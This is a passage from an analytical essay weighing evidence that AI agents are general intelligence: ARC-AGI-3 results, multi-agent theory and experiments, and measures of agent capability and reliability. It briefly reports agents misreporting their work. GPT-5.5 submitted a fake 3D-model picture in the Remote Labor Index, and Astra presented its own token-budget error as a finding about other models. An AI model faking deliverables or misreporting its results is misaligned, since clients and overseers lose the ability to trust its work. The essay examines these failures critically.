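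ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness. That harness provides all the information a player needs, and the instructions tell the model that its reply will be available on the next turn. Astra could therefore have written down everything it would need. Judging what will matter later is part of intelligence, and agents on long tasks face the same problem whenever their history no longer fits in the context window. One could add that a general system should cope with unusual conditions, even if its developers trained it under more convenient ones.

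This is a reasonable standard for a future system, but it has no human baseline. Nobody asked the testers in San Francisco to rely only on notes from one move to the next. They might have written better notes than Astra, or done much worse than they did with their memories intact. The 62.7% score therefore shows that Astra depends on its harness, but not that it does worse than people would under the same restriction.

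The adapter result is more relevant to the claim that an agent is AGI, because agents on the market normally keep some record of their work.

Neither result rules out special preparation during training. A company could generate thousands of similar games and train a model on them, so that the model needs to learn less during the test. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, by accident or on purpose. For example, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct colour code for those puzzles although the prompt never mentioned it. The semi-private games in ARC-AGI-3 deliberately use different mechanics from the public ones, so such training would help less, but it could still help. ARC Prize also can't see the reasoning that OpenAI's adapter retains, so outsiders can't inspect everything that Astra carried from one move to the next.

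### Astra with a code interpreter

The 99.9% result is evidence of what a model can do with a good memory, not with tools. To test the model with tools, ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness from the Duke team that lets the model write and run programs.

PRO-LONG saves every move, the plan behind it and the resulting board in a log, which the model can search with code. Its prompt is about 30 lines long. Fox and colleagues compared it with a coding agent that had the same tools but no log. The log raised scores on the public games by an average of 18 points across several leading models, even though the agent without it could save its own notes and often did. A complete, searchable record was evidently more useful than notes the model had to choose in advance. GPT-5.5, which had scored 0.43% in the official test, reached 41.2% with PRO-LONG. The two tests used different games and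 tools, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of memory alone, but it suggests that the official score understated what the model could do.

Astra built its own software for each game. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another to predict the guards' patrols. It used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. As with the model that writes a program to read an undocumented weather file, the skill in the tools came from the model and not from an engineer. But the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools and doesn't compare them with the human baseline.

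### Models released since September

Several later models have also come close to a perfect score. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the foundation's December results, which again differ sharply between the two harnesses.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

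Fable 5.2's best listed score is 97.7%, presumably from the adapter, since its Standard score was 81.2%. The ranking depends on the harness. GPT-6.2 Astra leads in the adapter, though by margins too small to mean much in single runs, while Fable 5.2 leads clearly in the Standard harness. The best Standard score rose from 0.5% in March to 81.2% in November, so the objection that models can't manage with a minimal interface is quickly getting weaker. Smaller models are still far behind. Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, has a best listed score of 2.8%.

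ARC Prize doesn't claim that any of these systems is AGI. It said at launch that a perfect score would not be proof, and after Astra's results its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The games cover a small part of what people can learn to do. Their rules are fixed, the same move always has the same effect, and every level has a definite end, none of which is true of running a company or looking after a patient.

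ARC Prize's competition shows why success at these games isn't enough. The winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%, higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's Standard score, though on a different set of private games. Contestants could build systems specifically for ARC-AGI-3, so a system could score that high without being able to do anything else. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require a system to come up with new ideas as well as apply known ones.

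## Whether many specialists add up to general intelligence

Astra's results on the ARC games came from a single model with a good memory. Other systems divide the work among many models, and under the second premise, whatever those models achieve together counts as the system's own achievement. This is hard to justify for a program that routes problems to a thousand narrow solvers, because it can't combine two skills or handle a problem outside the solvers' fields. Some researchers think better coordination could overcome both limits and that AGI may first arrive this way.

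### Societies of mind and markets of services

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), the computer scientist Marvin Minsky described a mind as a large collection of simple agents, none of which can think by itself. When a child builds a tower, for example, separate agents find a block, pick it up and put it in place. As Clark's example of the neuron shows, the parts of a thinking system don't have to think. But the parts of a brain develop together and adapt to one another for years, whereas companies train specialist models separately and someone has to make them work together afterwards. The brain is therefore weak evidence that combining specialist models is a practical way to build a general system.

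Eric Drexler's 2019 Comprehensive AI Services model applied the idea to the economy rather than the mind. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) summarises it as the view that superintelligent abilities are more likely to come from coordinating many task-specific services than from one agent. Drexler also counted the development of new services as a service. That matters for generality because a system with a fixed catalogue can only route requests to the services it already has, while one that can add a translator for an unlisted language isn't confined to the fields it started with. Much of the general ability would then belong to whatever designs and trains the new services.

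### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork". General intelligence would arise in a network of agents with complementary skills, even if no single agent had it. They define AGI as a system that can do any task people routinely do.

Several conditions would have to hold for specialist agents to add up to general intelligence. The agents need different strengths, which can come from their training, tools or harnesses. A harness built for one field often makes an agent better there and worse elsewhere, so even agents that run on the same model can specialise. The agents also have to find each other and exchange work. Tomašev and colleagues think standards such as MCP and Agent2Agent may matter as much as progress in the agents' own skills. Something then has to match each task to a suitable agent. An orchestrator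 could do this, or agents might borrow or buy skills from each other instead.

The last condition is economic. A leading model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough, which creates demand for specialists. If connecting agents and reorganising work around them costs a lot, the network of agents will stay sparse. If standards make connection almost free, it could grow very quickly. The demand for cheaper models is a good reason to expect many specialist agents, but a market of them can be large and efficient without being able to do everything people can.

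Their example is a group of agents producing a financial report. One agent plans the work, another searches for news and company filings, another extracts the figures, and another runs code to analyse the trends. In this scenario, none of them can produce the report alone, but they differ mostly in their tools. A single general model with a search engine, a document reader and a code interpreter could attempt every step, so the example only weakly supports the claim that a group can have an ability its members lack.

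Tomašev and colleagues also compare the network to a research institution, which can solve problems that no polymath could solve alone. But everyone who works there is already generally intelligent. A chemist who joins a biology project can learn the vocabulary, notice that a colleague has misunderstood a result and work out whom to ask about it. A model that only reads X-rays can do none of this. The hypothesis is more plausible if the agents are already fairly broad and each has a few gaps that others can fill. Tomašev and colleagues allow for this, and suggest that the agents might be copies of one base model, but then much of the network's breadth would already be in the base model.

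A patchwork AGI could emerge without anyone noticing, because no single product would cross a threshold on a test. Tomašev and colleagues would look for a network that routinely solves tasks none of its members can solve alone, across enough cognitive domains to count as general. This criterion is suitably demanding because it requires breadth and a comparison with each member working alone. The researchers would also track the hardest tasks that groups of agents complete and watch for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. The change might be gradual, or sudden if someone introduced a much better orchestrator.

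Tomašev and colleagues would still call a network a patchwork AGI, though in a weaker sense, if its agents set the objectives and hired people only for narrow expert tasks or physical work. They concede that human help arguably makes the idea trivial, because agents that can consult people on anything can rely on those people's general intelligence.

The hypothesis concerns a future network rather than the agents on sale now. The organisations consulted for *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* had not yet deliberately connected such agents across business functions.

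### A formal argument for specialists

Liao and colleagues try to prove that a system of specialists will learn better than one model trained on everything. They begin with what they call the average trap. Suppose a model has one adjustable weight, θ. The best value of θ is 0 for one task and 10 for another, and the loss on each task is the square of θ's distance from that task's best value. A model trained equally on both settles at 5 and has a loss of 25 on each, while two specialists would have no loss. If loss on the second task counts four times as much, the model settles at 8, which reduces its loss on the second task but increases it on the first.

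For a model with many weights, the average penalty is approximately:

Σ (αₖ / 2) × (θ* − θₖ)ᵀ Hₖ (θ* − θₖ), summed over every task k

Here αₖ is task k's share of the work, θ* is the single model's weights, θₖ is the best weights for that task, and Hₖ measures how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from θₖ. Liao and colleagues argue that the penalty grows as the tasks become more varied, so it would be largest for a model trained for everything.

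The rest of the argument is about how much data learning requires. A developer needs roughly 10 examples to have one within about a tenth of every point on a line of length 1. The same spacing takes about 100 examples in a square and about 10 billion in a ten-dimensional cube. Real data usually varies in far fewer ways than its format allows. A photograph of a face may contain a million pixels, but much of the difference between two photographs comes from the person, the pose and the lighting. Liao and colleagues therefore distinguish D, the number of dimensions in which all the data sits, from d, the much smaller number that a single field uses.

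They say that a single model's error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/D), where N is the number of training examples and D is the number of dimensions the model has to learn. Each of K specialists gets N/K examples but only has to learn d dimensions, so its error shrinks in proportion to (N/K)^(−1/d). The specialists' total error, in simplified form, is proportional to K × N^(−1/d).

Suppose there are five specialists, a million examples, ten dimensions overall and two in each field, and every constant in the formulas equals 1.

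| System | Calculation | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1,000,000^(−1/10) | 0.25 |
| Five specialists and a perfect router | 5 × 200,000^(−1/2) | 0.011 |
| Five specialists and a router that is wrong 10% of the time | 0.011 + 0.1 × 0.5 | 0.061 |

The penalty of 0.5 for choosing the wrong specialist comes from one version of their formula, 1 − √(1/(K − 1)). The penalty increases with K because narrower specialists have less in common. Even with the imperfect router, the specialists do better than the single model, and they would continue to do so until the router was wrong about 48% of the time. But routing mistakes now cause more than four-fifths of the specialists' error, and training the specialists further would not remove that part.

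### Problems with the derivation

The comparison lets only the specialists benefit from the data's simple structure. Liao and colleagues assume that the data lies in a few simple regions, but they calculate the single model's error as if it had to learn the entire ten-dimensional space, most of which is empty. A very simple program could answer each new question by copying the answer to the most similar example it has seen. If the examples and the new questions all lie on five flat sheets inside the larger space, the nearest example is about 200,000^(−1/2), or 0.002, away, however many dimensions surround the sheets. That distance matches the error of each specialist in the table, and the specialists' total is 0.011 only because the formula adds all five errors. The program needs no router, except perhaps where two sheets meet.

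Samory Kpotufe proved a result of this kind in 2011, showing that nearest-neighbour methods adapt to the dimension the data really has, and Ryumei Nakada and Masaaki Imaizumi proved a similar result for deep neural networks in 2020. These theorems remove the reason for assuming that a language model must learn at the slower rate, and without that assumption the specialists' advantage in the example disappears. However, they don't guarantee that a model trained in the usual way will learn at the faster rate.

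The average trap also depends on tasks competing for the same weights. A model with one weight has to compromise, but a large model can distinguish tasks from its input and respond differently to each. In an experiment Chang describes, every leading model tested answered 11 to "8 − 3" after two examples in which a minus sign meant addition. The same weights normally give 5, so each model handled two conflicting tasks without giving an answer between 5 and 11. Training on one task can make a model worse at another, which researchers call negative transfer, so the trap has some basis. But when Liao and colleagues compare error rates, they assume a model large enough to fit all its training data. Such a model could do well on every task's examples with little or no compromise.

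The specialists' gain, which Liao and colleagues call exponential, is exponential only in the number of dimensions. On the paper's assumptions, to reach an error of 0.1, a single model needs ten times as much data for each extra dimension. The gain grows polynomially with the amount of data, N. In the example, the ratio of the specialists' error to the single model's is proportional to N^(−0.4), so ten times as much data makes the specialists' relative advantage about 2.5 times larger.

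They also combine the benefit of specialising and the cost of routing in one formula:

error ≤ K × C / N^(1/d) + penalty for a wrong choice × chance of a wrong choice

C is a constant. The paper labels the first term as decreasing when K grows, which would make the total error lowest at some intermediate number of specialists. As written, the term increases. With the numbers above and C = 1, it is 0.005 for five specialists and 0.05 for fifty. The routing term increases too, so the total error is lowest with one specialist, which is a single model. The paper may mean that narrower fields have fewer dimensions. If moving from five specialists to fifty reduced d from 2 to 1, the first term would fall to 0.00005. But the formula keeps d fixed, and the paper doesn't estimate how d would change for real work.

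### Replies to the objections

Liao and colleagues accept that real tasks overlap and add a number, γ, for the share of structure that tasks have in common. The data that specialists need, relative to a single model, is then proportional to:

K^d × ε^((1 − γ)(D − d))

Here ε is the target error. They say the advantage survives any overlap short of 100%, which is true only if the target error is small enough. At an error of 0.1 with no overlap, the formula gives the specialists an enormous advantage. With 90% overlap it gives 25 × 0.1^0.8, or about 4, which means the specialists need about four times as much data as the single model. A large overlap is plausible because legal work, accounting and programming all draw on language, arithmetic and knowledge of how people behave.

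They reply to the objection that larger single models will be enough by arguing that no model leads on every benchmark, that scaling brings diminishing returns, and that few researchers are completely satisfied with one model even for programming. These are reasons to try combining models, but they don't favour narrow specialists, because a system could also combine several general models with different strengths.

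Another objection is that mixture-of-experts models already divide work in this way. Liao and colleagues treat the success of these models as support for their theory, and reply that agents can also use outside tools and work in more complicated arrangements. But if a single model can get the benefits of routing work to experts, those benefits aren't a reason to prefer separate agents.

Liao and colleagues blame the frequent failures of multi-agent systems on poor design. In their theory, a mistake's effect on the final result depends on how strongly each agent along the way reacts to it. If five agents in a row each double the error they receive, an early mistake ends up 32 times as large. Adding a checker that lets through only a tenth of the error reduces this to about three times. They therefore recommend placing checkers after long chains of work and votes before critical decisions.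 This is sensible, but their theorem guarantees success only for well-designed systems. Anyone could explain away a failure as bad design unless researchers can measure a design's quality before seeing its results.

The router remains the hardest part to justify. It can easily send a tax question to a tax model, but a tenant who writes about black mould, a child's cough and unpaid rent may need medical, legal and building advice, and the router has to identify the mould as the connection between all three. Dividing up an unfamiliar problem and recognising when the parts don't fit together are much of what people mean by general intelligence, so a proof that assumes near-perfect routing already assumes much of what it is meant to explain. Liao and colleagues reply that agents can collect almost unlimited training data for the router by acting in the world. That may work for jobs with quick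 feedback, such as programming, but there are rarely many examples of unusual problems.

### Experiments with teams of agents

The theory predicts that specialists will beat generalists, but the most careful experiments test something slightly different, which is whether a team beats one agent running on the same model. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, gave every arrangement the same tools and instructions, and matched the total number of steps. A single agent competed with four kinds of team:

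- independent agents, whose answers a final step joined together without comparing them;
- centralised teams, in which an orchestrator directed the others;
- decentralised teams, in which the agents discussed the task with each other;
- hybrid teams, which had an orchestrator and some direct discussion.

The changes in this table are relative to the single agent's score, so the 80.8% gain in finance is a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

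| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Repairing software | Above 45% for most models | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

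On a sixth benchmark, which involved work at a computer's command line, independent agents did 2% better than a single agent and centralised teams did 19% worse.

The records of the runs explain much of the contrast. In finance, a single agent looked through one source after another and covered none thoroughly, while a team could examine several at once. To craft a stone wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and made the wall. A team had one agent look up the recipe, another check the inventory and a third do the crafting, although the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory. Sending messages to each other took effort that a single agent could spend on the task.

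Kim and colleagues found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent when the single agent could already pass more than about 45% of the tasks. The office tasks were a partial exception. If the pattern holds, teams will add less on any given task as models improve, but people will also attempt harder tasks on which a single agent fails. This counts against the expectation that coordination will supply what individual models lack, because the need for coordination may shrink.

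The results support Liao and colleagues on the value of checking. Independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times, by a measure based on the extra work that coordination failures caused. The effect on task failures was much smaller, as teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents did. Some samples were small. Each combination attempted only 20 of the software repairs, so one task changed a score by five percentage points.

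Each of these teams used a single model, so no agent had training that the others lacked. The experiment therefore measures what organisation adds to a given model. It does not show whether models with different skills would gain more. Su and colleagues' Orchestrator combined different models, but it relied heavily on GPT-5, which was already general.

Teams of agents often use more computation than a single agent, which can make their design look better than it is. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave a single agent and five kinds of team the same limit on the number of tokens they could use for thinking. They tested four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, on two sets of questions that required linking several facts, such as finding the population of the city where a film's director was born.

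| Thinking limit | Single agent | Best team on average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 tokens | 41.8% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 tokens | 42.6% | 42.3% |

Tran and Kiela discount the smallest token limit because it left no room for useful reasoning. At higher limits, the single agent was usually the best system or statistically tied with the best, though teams won in some cases. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5,000 tokens, two agents that criticised each other's answers scored 47.0% on the harder questions, against 41.9% for the ordinary single agent. Telling the single agent to analyse the question before answering raised its score to 45.5%, only 1.5 points below the pair.

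They explain the general result with a theorem from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can see, and M the messages that agents in a team write on the basis of C. Then:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

A summary of a contract can't contain more information about the contract than the full text does, so an agent that reads only the summary can't do better than an ideal reader of the full text. Real models aren't ideal readers, however. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the words in the context with random ones, a team of agents that worked in steps did better than a single agent. The single agent stayed ahead when they instead added irrelevant sentences on similar topics.

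The theorem also doesn't cover true specialists. It assumes that the messages depend only on information available to the single agent, but a model trained on medical records or a tool that searches a private database adds information that isn't in the context. So the theorem gives a good reason not to split a job among copies of one model without need, but that reason doesn't apply to consulting a model with different knowledge.

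Their results also show the importance of choosing well between answers. In one comparison using Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent got 33.1% of 1,175 questions right and the team that worked in steps got 28.7%. They succeeded on partly different questions, and at least one of them was right 39.2% of the time, so a perfect judge choosing between their answers could have beaten both. But the judge would have to recognise the right answer when one of the systems had got it wrong, which requires much of the ability that the questions test.

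Bad organisation can also waste a model's ability. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,642 records from seven multi-agent frameworks running on older models such as GPT-4o. The systems failed between 41% and 86.7% of the time, in 14 ways. The main causes were poor system design, poor coordination between agents and inadequate checking. Redesigns improved results by up to 15.6%, which supports Liao and colleagues' view that design matters. But that gain was modest compared with the failure rates, so the redesigns left most of the problem unsolved.

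### Ten thousand agents and one proof

OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations is the most impressive result so far from a very large group of agents. It shows that solutions to the equations can develop a singularity in finite time, meaning that the predicted speed of the fluid grows without limit. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that whether smooth fluid motion can break down had been an open question for roughly 90 years. About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). That is equivalent to one agent working without a break for about 100 years.

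OpenAI says it used an internal model, so most of the agents were presumably copies of that model, not specialists in different branches of mathematics. If so, the run is a poor example of narrow abilities adding up to a general one, and better evidence of what a large organisation can add to an already very capable model.

Running many agents can turn a small chance of success into a large one. If each agent works independently and has a 1 in 5,000 chance of finding the crucial idea, there is an 86% chance that at least one of 10,000 agents will find it. With a weaker model, whose agents each have a 1 in 10 million chance, the same number of agents would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance. Adding agents doesn't help if the model can't come up with the idea.

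Organisation can do more than repeat attempts, though. Suppose a proof has ten steps and an agent has a 10% chance of getting each one right. An agent that tries all ten without checking any of them succeeds once in 10 billion attempts. If the system can check each step and save the ones that work, the same model needs only about ten attempts per step, or 100 in total. But the improvement comes from checking and saving the steps. A single agent with a notes file and a proof checker could make the same 100 attempts one after another, so having many agents would mainly save time.

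On this account, the mathematical ability was in the model, while the organisation made the search wide and fast enough to succeed within days. Two further runs would test this. The first would use 10,000 copies of a much weaker model, and the organisation would deserve more of the credit if they succeeded. The second would give a single agent the same total amount of computing, and its success would show that the number of agents affected only the speed. Chang, who thinks a model needs a separate coordination layer, would expect coordination to matter a great deal in either case.

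People may also have contributed to the result. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) notes that the result is controversial. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, part of the direction came from outside the group of agents. Terence Tao's November 2026 post on the unforced singularity describes a later proof by Buckmaster and Alpöge, made with a great deal of help from AI, which doesn't need the outside force that OpenAI's proof uses. Other kinds of organisation, besides a company running its own agents, can therefore produce such results.

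None of this shows that the group of agents is general, because a proof in one area of mathematics is evidence of depth. To test the group's breadth, OpenAI could give the same 10,000 agents, with the same harness, tasks involving a disputed contract, a hospital's staff rota and an unfamiliar machine. It would also need to give each task to a single copy of the model. If the group succeeded only where one copy did, its breadth would come from the model rather than from the agents working together.

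## What capability claims about agents establish

The third premise of the argument for AGI is that present agents do the required range of work. People defend it with several kinds of evidence, some much weaker than others.

A single success proves that a system can do something at least once. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run is a clear example because a computer checked the proof, so nobody has to repeat the run to accept it. One success is often enough in mathematics, since a theorem only needs to be proved once. But a payroll clerk has to get the wages right every month, so one correct payroll is little evidence that an agent can do that job unless the report also gives the number of attempts.

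| Evidence | Recent example | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| One success | The Navier–Stokes proof | The system can do this at least once |
| A benchmark score | Astra's 97.6% on very hard mathematics problems | It does well on these tasks, in this harness |
| A time horizon | 27 hours for the best public models | It completes about half of tasks of this kind and length |
| Finished jobs that a client would accept | 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index | It could have done this share of such jobs |
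| Use or spending | Up to $23,000 a day on coding agents for one researcher | Someone finds it worth the money, with whatever help people give it |

Spending is a poor guide to what agents can do alone. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports the $23,000 figure for the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers. A company is unlikely to spend that much on something useless, but it would pay the same whether the agent finished the work alone or a researcher had to step in.

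Benchmark scores are more informative, but a high score in one field doesn't imply a high score in another. The results that the AGI Society collected for Astra include 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests operating a computer through its screen and keyboard, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work.

Averages hide uneven performance across fields. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports index scores of 166 for Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra's lead came from mathematics, where it set a record of 170. In software engineering, Astra scored 164 and Fable 167, so a company choosing a coding agent by the overall score would have picked the weaker one.

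The choice of tasks also matters. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first in late November, despite poor results in software engineering. Kan and colleagues left out fields such as government and real estate because they wanted to track the work in which they expect the best models to matter most. That choice is sensible for an investor, but it weakens the benchmark as evidence of generality because it excludes the fields where they expect AI to matter less.

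### Time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in early 2025. It gives people and models the same tasks, mostly in software and AI research, and fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to how long the task takes people.

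*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours. This means that the agent succeeds at about half of the tasks that would take a person 12 hours. It doesn't mean that the agent can work for 12 hours, and it may finish such a task in minutes. Tasks have to be much shorter for the agent to fail less often, and METR's estimate of the same model's horizon at 80% success was about one hour.

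The curve has this form:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and the 80% horizon is one hour, b is about 0.56, and the model would complete roughly 65% of four-hour tasks and 32% of 48-hour tasks. Because success declines slowly with length, a model can have a long 50% horizon and still fail one in five tasks that take a person an hour.

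*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the best public models had reached a time horizon of 27 hours at 50% success on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If success rates still fall with task length as they did for Opus 4.6, the time horizon at 80% success is a little over two hours.

These estimates are rough at the top of the range. A January update from METR (2026) enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228. The number that would take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. The new tasks also raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%, although neither model had changed. For Opus 4.6, Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66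 hours, which is wide because the model could already do nearly everything in the set.

The harness made less difference in METR's tests than in the ARC-AGI-3 games. When METR moved its tests to different software, Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon on the old tasks fell from 289 minutes to 270, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. These changes are small compared with the confidence intervals.

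### Jobs that a client would accept

The Remote Labor Index tests whether an agent could replace a freelancer on a whole project. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built it from 240 real commissions, which 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) describes. The commissions came from 358 freelancers on the website Upwork, covered 23 fields from architecture to audio production, and were worth more than $144,000 in total. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with the professional's. The agent passes if a reasonable client would accept its work.

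In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5% of the projects. Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Cowork product later passed about 4.2%, and by July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had passed 16.1%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported pass rates of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. On nearly six projects in ten, the best agent still produced work that a client would probably have rejected.

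Some of the early rise came from a better harness. In July the agents got a critic, a second agent that played a demanding client. It opened the files, compared them with the brief and returned the work for changes. The tests also gave each agent 24 hours, a powerful graphics chip and tools for operating a computer. The spending limit per project was $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models, because Fable's tokens cost more.

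US export controls interrupted Fable 5's test after 218 of the 240 projects. Even if it had failed the remaining 22, it would have passed 14.6% of the 240, well above the 8.3% passed by the runner-up, Claude Opus 4.8.

Human judges were essential. AI judges tried by the Center for AI Safety overrated GPT-5.5's work almost threefold and Opus 4.8's about two and a half times. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake picture of a 3D model. Only a judge who opened the model and inspected its shape could detect the fake, and that kind of work is difficult for agents.

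Projects that took people longer were not reliably harder for the agents, although in programming longer tasks do tend to be harder for them. We therefore can't use a 27-hour horizon on software tasks to predict whether an agent will manage a three-hour animation. The agent might fail because it can't see that the movement looks wrong, and making the project shorter would not fix that.

### Tests on an organisation's own work

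Epoch AI tested agents on jobs that its staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research, and marked the results as it would mark an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average in October. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that Fable 5.2 met 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index. None of the six models tested in November met the full standard on any task.

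An agent that scores 65% may have done less than 65% of the job, because the requirements it meets may be the easy ones and a person still has to find and repair the rest. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. Anyone who trusted the report would have been misled about the models, even if Astra had done everything else well.

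When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style and given many examples, Fable 5.1 put too much into one chart. In November the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference is a serious weakness in an agent that has to decide when it has finished.

The November result makes the models look slightly less capable than they are. Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. Two Claude models also analysed a data centre as well as Epoch expects of a contractor, though not as well as it expects of an employee.

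OpenAI has similar figures for its research staff. Its *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

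Researchers chose which tasks to give the agents, which could bias the estimate in either direction. They may have kept the tasks they expected an agent to fail for themselves, which would make the agents look better. Or they may have handed over harder tasks as the agents improved, in which case the rise from 23% to 46% understates the progress.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Long jobs punish small error rates. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the job, it completes a job of 100 steps with this probability:

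0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

To complete nine such jobs in ten, the agent would need to get about 99.9% of the steps right.

Real agents can notice a mistake and go back. Suppose an agent makes an error in 1% of its steps but catches and repairs nine in every ten errors. Only 0.1% of its steps do lasting damage, so it completes 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, of its 100-step jobs. Better checking can therefore extend the length of job an agent can complete as much as better skill at each step can. Checking works well where a mistake leaves a visible trace, such as a failed software test, but it can't undo an email already sent to the wrong customer.

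The number of attempts also changes what a score means. Take an agent that succeeds 60% of the time, independently on each attempt. The chance of at least one success in five is:

1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 99%

The chance of five successes in a row is:

0.6⁵ ≈ 8%

An agent could do well when a company publishes the best of its five attempts, yet fail a customer who needs it to work every day from Monday to Friday. The best of five is a fair measure when a good attempt is easy to recognise, as it is with a proof checker. A customer booking flights needs to know how often the agent succeeds on all five attempts.

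A 60% average can also come from an agent that always succeeds on six kinds of task and always fails on the other four. Repeating a task wouldn't help that agent, but its owner could learn which jobs to give it, which would make it easier to use. Benchmarks that run each task once can't distinguish between the two agents.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, therefore measure four things besides average success. Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it copes with small changes, such as a reworded request. Predictability is whether anyone can tell in advance when it will fail, and safety is how much harm its failures do. Rabanser and colleagues tested 14 models on two benchmarks and found that large recent gains in ability had produced only small gains in reliability. These models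 predate Fable 5 and Astra, so the size of the gap may have changed. The distinction between ability and reliability still matters because the firms Pan and colleagues interviewed named reliability as their biggest problem.

### Faulty benchmarks

Sometimes a score misstates even how well an agent did the test's own tasks. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examines widely used tests of agents for this problem. One benchmark simulates an airline's customer service and checks the database after each conversation. In some tasks the right response is to refuse the customer and leave the database alone, so an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent running on GPT-4o. Another benchmark, in which agents fix real software bugs, used too few tests to catch every wrong fix.

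Zhu and colleagues found that errors of this sort could misstate an agent's performance by up to 100% in relative terms, so a reported 40% might really be 20%. Errors can also make agents look worse than they are, for example when a task description leaves out something the agent needs.

Good testers keep finding faults in their own tests. In its January update, METR removed 15 tasks and revised 53 others, typically because a description was confusing, an agent could cheat easily, or the scoring contained an error. A claim based on one benchmark is therefore weak until someone has read a sample of the agent's work.

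### From checkable tasks to messy ones

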